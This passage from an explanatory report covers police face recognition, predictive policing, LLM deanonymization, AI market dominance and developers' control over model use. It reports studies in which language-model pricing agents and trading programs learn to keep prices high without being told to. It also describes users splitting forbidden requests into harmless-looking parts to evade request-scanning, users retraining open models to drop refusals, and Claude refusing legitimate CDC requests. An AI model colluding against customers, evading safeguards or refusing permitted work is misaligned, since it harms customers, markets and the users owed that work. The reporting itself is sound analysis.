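The benefits are easier to see in individual cases. In South Wales, officers used face recognition to find a man who had followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. They arrested him within 48 hours, and he received a life sentence in 2021. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) adds that identifying someone from a picture used to take South Wales Police about fourteen days, and that the software cut this to minutes. In London, live cameras picked out a man wanted by the courts for almost ten years for harassing a woman. They also picked out a convicted paedophile holding hands with an eight-year-old girl, and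 he is now back in prison, according to The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*.

UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* reports that by November 2026 live cameras had contributed to more than 3,000 arrests in London since the start of 2024, and that over 2,000 of those arrested had appeared in court. More than a quarter of the arrests in the year to September 2025 involved violence against women and girls.

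In the London district of Croydon, police mounted facial recognition cameras on lampposts and buildings for six months. The cameras scanned 470,000 faces and led to 173 arrests, with one false alert, while local crime was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Police would have found some of the wanted people later without the cameras. Nobody can tell how much of the fall in crime the cameras caused without comparing Croydon to a similar district that had none. The police chose Croydon partly because its crime rate was high, and unusually high rates often fall by themselves.

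In a fairer trial, a lottery would decide which of several similar districts got cameras first. Police could also put volunteers on a test watchlist and have them walk past the cameras in ordinary crowds, to measure how many volunteers the software misses.

### Predicting crimes

Police have a worse record with software that predicts who will commit a crime, or where. Chicago's police used a program to list the people most likely to be involved in a shooting, as a gunman or a victim. *Predictions put into practice* (2016), a study by Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the research institute RAND, compared 426 people on an early version of the list with similar people who weren't on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to be shot, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting.

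Officers had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and Saunders and her colleagues suspected that some used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened. If they were right, a program meant to protect people had become a list of suspects. This spread of a system beyond the purpose that justified it is called function creep. The police said later versions were better, but Chicago stopped using the list in 2019.

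Other programs predicted where crimes would happen. For *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, checked 23,631 predictions that a company then called PredPol made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or under half a percent, matched a later reported crime of the predicted type. Patrols could have made correct predictions look wrong by deterring crimes, but a Plainfield police captain said officers rarely used the software, so that probably doesn't explain the result.

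PredPol, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes gunshot detectors, hired its engineers and took over its patents. It sells a program that plans patrols. Many police forces now put more effort into finding known people and vehicles, using face matching, number-plate cameras and software that combines records. This is easier than predicting crime because the wanted person or car already exists. These tools also work better, which gives officials more reason to use them for other purposes.

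### How far the London cameras have spread

The Metropolitan Police first used live face recognition at a protest in May 2026, during an anti-immigration march. That is a more serious change than putting cameras on Oxford Street, because people may stay away from a protest if they think the police will identify them. Besides people wanted for arrest, the watchlists include people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop just to check that they are obeying the conditions.

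Police usually make a new watchlist for each deployment and then discard it. Ben Russell, who leads national policing on face recognition, wants a national list of serious offenders as well. In LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*, he gives the example of a football match between teams from London and Manchester, where officers who have only London's data may miss a wanted man from Manchester. He said that including people from the whole country would be disproportionate. The government has said it will consider letting police use passport and driving licence photos.

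The passport proposal would be the biggest change. Photographs that people gave the government so they could travel could become a permanent police line-up of most adults. The proposal could also make the technology less accurate, because false matches rise roughly in proportion to the number of photographs, unless the police raise the threshold for a match. If live cameras checked faces against 17 million photographs instead of 17,000, London's ten false alerts a year could become about 10,000.

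Police have sometimes failed to keep to existing limits on surveillance. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found custody images still available for facial recognition searches when forces should have deleted them. Only two forces in England and Wales had audited the correct number of searches, while 22 sent in incomplete information or none.

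The newest tool, which lets police photograph someone with a phone and search custody pictures for a match, has narrower rules. In a London pilot that began in November 2026, 100 officers can use it after an arrest or detention, or when they suspect someone of an offence and think the person has given false details or refused to give any. The government has also promised a law on police face recognition and a regulator that can pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The regulator will be most useful if it can forbid new uses before police start to rely on them.

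### When software does the reading

Cameras have recorded city streets for decades, and governments have long been able to intercept messages. But governments usually lacked enough people to review all the footage and messages. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 to watch a population of about 16 million.

Suppose a million people each write 1,000 words a day in emails and texts. A clerk who reads 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 words in an eight-hour day, so reading everything would take more than 8,000 clerks. If a language model reads a million words for a dollar, the same job would cost $1,000 a day.

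Language models also make it easier to link records. Older software could link two databases easily if both contained the same reference number. A model can read a tenancy application, a police note and text messages, work out that a nickname in one refers to a person named in another, and write a summary. An officer can then ask in plain English who met whom. This can save detectives weeks on a legitimate case, but it can also save weeks for an official compiling a list of everyone who criticised the mayor.

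The base-rate problem remains. A model that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those million people each day would give the police 1,000 innocent people to investigate daily. The police could use a second model to check the results, but it wouldn't catch errors that both models make, such as taking the same joke seriously.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI can identify the people behind anonymous accounts. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, and removed the direct clues. AI agents correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The agents also appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, though the researchers couldn't confirm every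 match.

These forum users were probably easier to identify than most people because they had never tried hard to hide. In a more difficult test, which linked two accounts of the same person on Reddit's film forums, an AI method found only 2.8% of the matches when the researchers required 99% of its answers to be right. Lermen and colleagues think a skilled investigator could use the same clues. AI lowers the cost of doing so. A police force might once have had a detective spend a day identifying an account that threatened a school, but not 10,000 accounts that criticised the police. At $4 per account, the force could now try to identify all 10,000 for $40,000.

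### Immigration enforcement in the United States

US immigration enforcement is a good test of function creep, because it uses data and cameras that others gathered or installed for different purposes. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) finds, detains and deports people who are in the country illegally. In June 2025, the technology news site 404 Media reported that ICE officers had an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs for a name and immigration status. The app relies on a system that the border agency built to check travellers entering and leaving the country. According to an internal document that 404 Media published later that year, people can't refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of American citizens.

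The Department of Homeland Security, which includes both agencies, says the app is a lawful and accurate way to check identity and immigration status during operations, and that its matching threshold is deliberately high. It can also reasonably argue that the data were collected to check immigration status. That justification is weaker for citizens, whom the government photographed on their return from a holiday without suspecting them of anything.

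How officers treat a match matters at least as much. Under police rules in Britain and many American cities, a match is a lead that needs other evidence. But Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that an apparent match was a definitive finding. He said officers could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate. If he is right, ICE has dropped the safeguard that the Kentucky judge considered essential, and a mistake can lead it to detain or deport a citizen.

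Many American towns bought number-plate cameras from a company called Flock to find stolen cars and solve violent crimes. The cameras form a nationwide network that police in one state can search for cars in another. In May 2025, 404 Media found that local officers had run searches and given reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE", although ICE had no contract with Flock at the time. An officer might reasonably see this as ordinary cooperation with federal agents. But residents who had agreed to the cameras because of car theft never got to decide whether they wanted them used for deportations, and the town council that bought the system may not have known about the searches.

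Neither example required a fault in the software. The information already existed, searching it was cheap, and a new administration had different priorities.

### Police purchases and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, examines surveillance in China, where the government openly wants it for political control. The paper compares government purchase records with news reports of protests and other unrest. After unrest in an area, the local police bought more face-recognition AI. Later, conditions that usually encourage protest, such as good weather, led to less unrest in areas that had bought more of this technology.

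The weather comparison helps because calm and troubled places differ in many ways, and nobody chooses the weather. It can't fully separate the software's effect from that of other things the police may have bought or done at the same time, and news reports miss many small protests. The study is fairly good evidence that buying the software helps a government suppress unrest. Beraja and colleagues also found that companies with police contracts later developed more software, including products for ordinary customers, so spending on repression helped fund innovation.

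Controlling unrest was probably one of the purposes from the start, so this isn't function creep in the strict sense. But the same kind of camera can help find a wanted rapist or discourage a demonstration, and more accurate software makes it more effective for both. Democracies therefore depend on their courts, legislatures and regulators to prevent its use against demonstrations, as the European Union has tried to do by law.

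### Surveillance by criminals

Criminals also use surveillance. A 2025 audit by the US Justice Department's inspector general, which examined how the FBI protects itself from surveillance, describes a hacker hired by Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel. Someone connected to the cartel told the FBI about the hacker in 2018. He watched people entering and leaving the American embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. He used the official's phone number to obtain call records and location data, and used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people the official met. The cartel used the information to intimidate and, in some cases, kill potential witnesses and informants.

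The audit doesn't say that the hacker used AI. But going through call records and hours of video was slow work for a specialist, and AI now makes that kind of work cheaper. Police who build a large camera network therefore have to consider who else might get into it, as well as what their own officers might do with it.

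## Does AI give companies lasting economic dominance?

A company can have the best AI model for a month without becoming dominant. Economists say a company has market power if it can keep its prices well above its costs without losing so many customers that lower prices would earn it more. That power is lasting if rivals can't take it away even when they have years to catch up. A company has political power if it can shape the laws it has to follow, which it can do without the best product. Seizing control of a state, the danger Forethought describes, would be a much bigger step.

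People often treat evidence of one of these as evidence of another. Record spending on data centres, for example, shows that a company is rich and ambitious, but not that its customers would struggle to switch to a competitor.

### What could make a lead last

Developing a leading model is so expensive that size is an advantage. If a model costs $10 billion to develop, a company with a billion customers spends $10 per customer, while a rival with 100 million spends $100. Size helps less with running the model, because each answer takes about as much chip time for a big company as for a small one.

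A rival doesn't have to own its chips either. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, which makes competing models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). High computing costs keep small start-ups out, but they may protect data centre owners more than model makers.

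The loop between market share and data that Whittlestone and Clarke describe could also entrench the leaders. This effect is most plausible where customers reveal something that nobody else can see, such as the step at which insurance claims usually go wrong. It is less plausible in programming or mathematics, where developers can produce training examples without customers because a computer can check a model's answers. Competitors can also train their models on a leading model's answers.

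AI that speeds up AI research is the mechanism that worries people most. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's stock market filing, Anthropic's business plan centers on achieving this, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

Suppose one company is three months ahead of another, and that a company's AI makes its research four times as fast once the AI reaches a certain level. The leader's AI reaches that level first, and the company makes a year's worth of progress in the next three months. Its lead grows from three months of ordinary progress to twelve. But then the follower's AI reaches the same level and the follower covers those twelve months of progress in three, so it is still three months behind.

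Faster research widens a company's lead over its rival but doesn't necessarily make that lead last longer. To stay ahead for good, the company would have to use its lead to stop the rival from catching up, perhaps by buying up scarce chips, keeping its methods secret or signing customers to long contracts.

Customers can also become dependent without a long contract. A programmer who asks a model simple questions can switch to another in minutes, but a company whose AI agents handle its invoices, with access to its files and years of adjustments, would have to test everything again. If a competing model would save that company $200,000 a year but switching would cost $500,000, the company would need two and a half years to recover the money. Few managers can guess which model will be cheapest by then, so many would keep the one they have.

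### Three trillion dollars of promises

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of this, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. The total includes $1.3 trillion for leases that haven't started, some of which run for 30 years. In March, Fortune (2026) put the same five companies' total at $969 billion. The two counts may differ in what they cover, but the increase is too large for that to explain it.

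A newcomer would struggle to match this. But the five companies are mostly competing with each other, and if one of them had already won, the other four would have little reason to sign such long leases. Stanciuc notes that some of the money isn't for data centres. The rest is a bet that customers will pay for the computing. This spending has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in, and the research company Gartner has warned that much of the investment may never pay off.

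### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's October 2026 filing shows how a few people can keep control of a company after selling most of it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the company created a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together can never have more than 49.9% of the vote, so the public generally can't change the result of a vote.

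Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock in the company, which they can do without weakening their control. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote the special share, it follows the public's vote. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three co-founders at the company.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to counterbalance the founders' power. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, its trustees choose a majority of the board but can't dismiss the chief executive directly. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi.

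Founders of many technology companies have special voting shares. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock. This makes Anthropic's arrangement less unusual, but it may still be just as important.

OpenAI has a different structure. In October 2025 it reorganised its business into a company, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove that company's directors. After the reorganisation, the foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. However, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation was largely supervising itself. Formal control can also mean little in practice. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but almost all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days.

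These arrangements determine who would benefit from dominance, but they don't create it. The founders could keep 50.1% of the votes in a company that was losing all its customers. The arrangements do weaken one possible check on a dominant company, because ordinary shareholders couldn't replace its leaders if they thought it was abusing its position.

AI companies also spend money on politics. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, backed a fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that wants stricter rules. This spending gives the industry political power, but companies sometimes use it to oppose each other.

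### How quickly rivals catch up

No AI company has kept the lead for long. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had replaced it by 18 November. Claude's lead is doubtful because it depends on running the model at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, it ties with its main rivals at 62 points, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Google ranked first overall in late November and Anthropic ranked first for website programming (ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026)).

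The best open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a public closed model first matched the best open model's score. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the model a month earlier, and it grows every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found an average gap of four months since January.

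So for any given ability, the leading company has a few months before customers can get something similar elsewhere, often for much less. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes these models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A leader can make a lot of money this way, but it has to keep developing new abilities.

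Prices for AI models have fallen sharply. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, the volume of paid text grew 44-fold between January and November 2026 while spending grew only 7.6-fold, so the average price fell by 83%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). Some of that fall comes from customers switching to cheaper models rather than companies cutting prices, but customers who can switch aren't locked in.

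OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to move, though, since the service is designed for switching models. Large companies behave differently. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites a Mozilla report in which 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed models and 57% used open ones. A company that runs its own model has to manage the hardware, security and updates. Even on OpenRouter, closed providers took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That figure is old, but it shows that a model can be popular without earning its developer much.

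Most people who download the best open models can't run them. The files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. So a customer who leaves OpenAI for an open model will probably run it in another company's data centre, perhaps Amazon's or Microsoft's. Model makers could compete fiercely while a few data-centre owners charge all of them for computing. The evidence against lasting dominance is fairly strong for model makers but much weaker for data-centre owners.

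### How pricing programs can learn not to compete

AI could also hurt customers without any one company becoming dominant. If several companies let software set their prices, the programs may learn to keep prices high without being told to and without communicating with each other.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed this in a simulation, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two companies sold similar products, and in each round a program for each company chose one of 15 prices. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of trial and error. Each kept a table with a score for every price it might charge in every situation, where the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 scores. The program usually chose the price with the highest score but sometimes tried another at random. It then updated the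 score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly the program changes its scores, and δ sets how much it counts future profit. The main experiment used a δ of 0.95; with a δ of zero, the program would count only the current round's profit.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result with an index:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

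An index of 0 means the companies earn what they would under ordinary competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopoly. Suppose two petrol stations would each make £1,000 a day if they competed and £1,500 if one owner set both prices. If each makes £1,400, the index is (1,400 − 1,000) ÷ (1,500 − 1,000), or 0.8. They have captured 80% of the extra profit they could gain by not competing, and their profits are 40% above the competitive level.

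The programs usually ended up between 0.7 and 0.9. The average was about 0.64 with three companies and 0.56 with four, so more competitors helped customers but didn't solve the problem.

To find out how the prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels over several more rounds. In the petrol example, a station that undercut its neighbour might make £1,900 on the first day. If the neighbour then cut its price too and each station made £1,000 a day for the next four days, the first station would earn £5,900 over the five days, compared with £7,000 if it had left its price alone. The programs had learned scores that reflected this difference, although they had no concept of an agreement.

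The programs typically took about 850,000 rounds to learn. A shop that changed its prices daily would need more than 2,300 years for that many rounds, and one that changed them every minute would need about 590 days. Companies could train the programs in a simulation first, but the simulation would have to resemble the real market. Real customers and costs also change much more than they did in Calvano's study.

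### Language models and trading programs

Language models do not need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had models such as GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. The models were given past prices and profits, and wrote notes to use in the next round. Within 300 rounds they were charging well above the competitive price, without being told to collude.

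Small changes in the instructions affected prices, which were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The models that charged more wrote notes with more concern about starting a price war. A shopkeeper could write either set of instructions in good faith and not know that one would lead to higher prices. Fish and her colleagues tested models that are now old, and newer ones might charge more or less.

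In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found something similar in a simulated financial market. Their programs had private information about an asset's value. A trader with such information makes more money by using it gradually, because a big order moves the price. But if several traders have the same information, each is tempted to trade heavily before the others do.

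The programs learned to hold back in two ways. When there were few random trades, a sudden price movement was a sign that one program had traded too aggressively, and the others responded by trading aggressively themselves. When random trades made prices too noisy for that, a program that lost money on a large trade, perhaps through bad luck, gave that strategy a low score and rarely tried it again. Since all the programs learned this way, they all became overcautious and made extra profit. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this "artificial stupidity". Either way, prices contained less information and other investors got worse deals.

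The second result is a problem for regulators. They can look for retaliation, but the timid programs never retaliate, and each just makes the same mistake as the others.

### Petrol and rents in real markets

All three studies are simulations, so they show that programs can learn to avoid competing, but not how often this happens in shops or on stock exchanges.

The best real-world evidence of learned collusion comes from German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, and Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). In local markets with two stations, profit margins rose by 28% when both seemed to have adopted the software, starting about a year after adoption, but didn't change when only one had. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing, which suggests that the software didn't just make stations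 better at setting prices.

The delay looks like learning, but the stations didn't say which of them used the software. Assad and colleagues inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its prices and how fast it responded to other stations. They also couldn't see how the software worked.

RealPage's rent software allegedly drew on competing landlords' private data, so it didn't need to learn to coordinate their rents by trial and error. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated that coordination through such software added about $25 a month to the average rent in 4.2 million apartments, or roughly $1.3 billion a year. They also found that landlords who used it cut rents faster when demand fell. The $25 estimate depends on a model of how landlords would have behaved without coordination, so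 it is less certain than a measured price.

RealPage's settlement with the Department of Justice still lets it train its models on competitors' private data that are at least a year old. The company also agreed to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents and to accept a monitor.

The courts could deal with RealPage because the landlords used the same supplier and shared their data. American law against price-fixing generally requires an agreement between competitors. If two petrol stations each buy ordinary pricing software and their prices rise, they have probably broken no law, because the owners shared nothing and never communicated.

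### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Financial software can also do enormous damage by accident. On 6 May 2010 an investment company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked American share prices. Its program aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute. According to a report by US regulators, the program took no account of price or time.

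High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then traded them rapidly back and forth. The selling program treated this trading as heavy demand and sold faster, finishing in about 20 minutes a sale that might normally have taken hours. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, and a few shares briefly traded for a penny. Then an automatic rule on the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Prices began to recover, and most of the loss was gone within half an hour.

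Navinder Sarao, a London trader, later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders to move the market, and prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash.

Within weeks, regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% in five minutes. In 2013 they replaced these with bands that block trades too far from recent prices. They also tightened the rules for the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7%, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020. Circuit breakers can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, almost 1,300 separate halts made it hard to work out what many investment funds were worth.

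Circuit breakers can miss failures like the one at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm. In the summer of 2012, a technician installed new trading software on seven of the firm's eight servers but forgot the eighth. On 1 August, a signal meant for the new software activated an old program still on that server. The old program kept sending orders because it no longer detected when a customer's order was complete.

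Knight's staff didn't know what was wrong. At one point they removed the new software from the seven good servers, which made those servers run the old program too. In 45 minutes Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The new circuit breakers halted only a handful of the affected stocks, because most of the prices didn't move far enough to trigger them.

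Knight needed an emergency rescue within days, and a competitor acquired it the next year. Knight bore most of the loss from its own mistake, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to make firms cautious. The flash crash was worse in this respect because much of the loss fell on people who had nothing to do with the selling program.

Neither accident involved advanced AI. Banks could now give similar jobs to language models, which are better at detecting that something is wrong. But if many funds relied on the same two or three models, those funds might all sell at the same moment. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put finance among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks.

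### Borrowing to build data centres

The debt that funds AI could cause a slower kind of financial accident. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

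Amazon's relationship with Anthropic is circular, because Amazon owns part of a company that has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing. If Anthropic's customers left, Amazon could lose one of its biggest buyers and much of the value of its Anthropic shares at the same time. Anthropic's payments to SpaceXAI alone should reach about $3.1 billion a month, while its revenue in the third quarter averaged $5.6 billion a month. But it has large cash reserves, which thezvi puts at $131 billion, against computing commitments of roughly $800 billion over many years.

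The opacity comes partly from accounting. In August the five big companies owed about $1.09 trillion under leases that hadn't begun and so weren't yet on their balance sheets, according to Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026). A lender who looks only at a company's reported debt could badly underestimate what the company has to pay.

If AI companies earn less than expected, the losses will reach lenders, pension funds and the builders of half-finished data centres. A circuit breaker wouldn't help much, since halting trade in a bond doesn't produce the money to repay it. But the Bank is warning of a risk, and the companies may well earn enough.

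A crash might also make dominance more likely. Fortune notes that earlier building booms ended in consolidation, with the long-term winners owning the infrastructure. Customers often benefited, for example from cheaper internet connections. But if weaker AI companies failed and the two or three richest bought their data centres cheaply, the survivors would face much less competition than they do now.

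### What would show lasting dominance

Market share, the obvious measure of dominance, can mislead. American competition authorities add up the squares of each company's percentage share and call a market highly concentrated if the total exceeds 1,800. Four equal AI companies would score 2,500, but if they keep overtaking each other, they may compete harder than ten companies whose ranking stays the same.

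A more useful test is what happens to a company after it loses its technical lead. The company has market power if customers stay for years and keep paying more than they would elsewhere, but if they leave, its lead was temporary. Anthropic faced something like this test in the third quarter of 2026, when, according to thezvi, its models were weak for a time compared with OpenAI's. Its revenue still grew 45% in three months, though more slowly than before. One quarter in such a fast-growing market is too little evidence to tell whether customers stayed because they were loyal or because they were trapped.

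Every year, regulators could ask large customers what it would cost to change supplier. A rising cost would be an early warning of lasting dominance. Regulators could also compare prices with the cost of running the models. If a company's margins stayed high for three or four years while rivals offered equally good models, competition would not be working. For data centres, the main measure is how much computing power a new developer can rent from its competitors, and at what price.

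A regulator could test pricing software by running the programs companies use against each other in a simulated market and calculating Calvano's index. Nobody can directly observe the competitive profit in a real market, but regulators could require companies to record when they adopt a program, so that researchers wouldn't have to guess the date as they did in Germany.

Raschka points out that public rankings also exclude unreleased models. A company that leads by three months in those rankings could be a year ahead with its unreleased models, and only an auditor with access to them could tell.

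## Can developers control how their systems are used?

Joseph Weizenbaum thought the researchers who developed speech recognition would have no say in who used it. AI companies have more control than those researchers did, because most customers use models that run in data centres the companies own or rent. This lets the companies set conditions, look for abuse and close accounts. But armies and intelligence agencies want models on their own secret networks, where the companies lose most of these powers.

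### What a developer can do

The simplest limit is a contract. The customer accepts terms of use that forbid activities such as tracking protesters, and the developer can end the contract if it finds out that the customer has broken them, but it may not find out.

Developers use software that scans requests and flags suspicious ones. A customer can get around it by splitting a forbidden job into harmless-looking parts. For example, an official could ask a model to list people who posted about a march, and a week later ask it to match some of those names with home addresses.

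Developers also train models to refuse some requests. A trained refusal still works on a computer the developer can't see, but the model has to rely on what the user tells it, and users can lie. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho cite a 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this.

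As a last resort, a developer can withdraw its service, though the customer may simply move to a rival.

Developers have a harder time controlling how a model is used when another company resells it. Claude reached the military's classified systems largely through Palantir's Maven, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Anthropic then depended on its partners to accept and apply its terms.

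In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how little control Anthropic has over Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies.

| Means of control | Ordinary commercial Claude | Claude Gov on a military network |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Anthropic can look for breaches | Anthropic can't see how the military uses the model |
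| Monitoring | Software flags harmful requests and can sometimes step in | Software scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't step in |
| Trained refusals | They work | They work, but the military tests each model before using it |
| Withdrawal | Anthropic can close an account | Anthropic can't shut down a model it has delivered |

On a classified network, the terms of use depend almost entirely on the customer's honesty, and only the model's training still limits what it will do.

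### Open-weight models

A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up nearly all of these controls, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data and attach a licence, but a licence is hard to enforce against a foreign army.

Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model for military work. Meta said this broke its rules, but it couldn't take the model back. Within days the company gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

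The Pentagon also wants open models, and has signed deals with Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, which both make them. TechSpot notes that users can inspect and modify such models, and quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that openness improves safety and security. His argument is reasonable for hidden flaws, since a buyer can examine an open model more thoroughly, but openness doesn't help if the buyer is misusing the model.

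### Pledges, pauses and withdrawals

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used its software to recognise objects in drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, but the project continued without it. That June Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms.

Google removed its list of banned AI uses in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by saying that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. By July, Google had a Pentagon contract for advanced AI. The following spring, hundreds of employees urged the company to refuse classified work, warning that harmful uses might happen without their knowledge. The Pentagon announced a classified deal with Google the same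 week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026).

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications. OpenAI then dropped that phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow national security work such as cyber defence. By the end of the year, it was working with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones.

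Neither change proves that the original promise was insincere. Google kept its pledge for more than six years, and a defence against drones may well save lives. But a company can change a voluntary policy whenever its leaders choose, so governments and citizens can't rely on it for long.

Companies also tried to limit police use of face recognition. In June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM left the general face-recognition business. Amazon paused police use of its software for a year, and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police until Congress regulated it. But police could still buy it from specialist companies such as Clearview AI.

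Microsoft provides the clearest example of a company withdrawing a service. In May 2025 it said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people. In August The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened another review. In September it found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services, though it kept other Israeli military contracts.

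Microsoft enforced its terms against an important customer. But it learned of the problem from journalists, partly because it didn't read the unit's files, out of respect for its customers' privacy. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted.

### Anthropic's contract and its two limits

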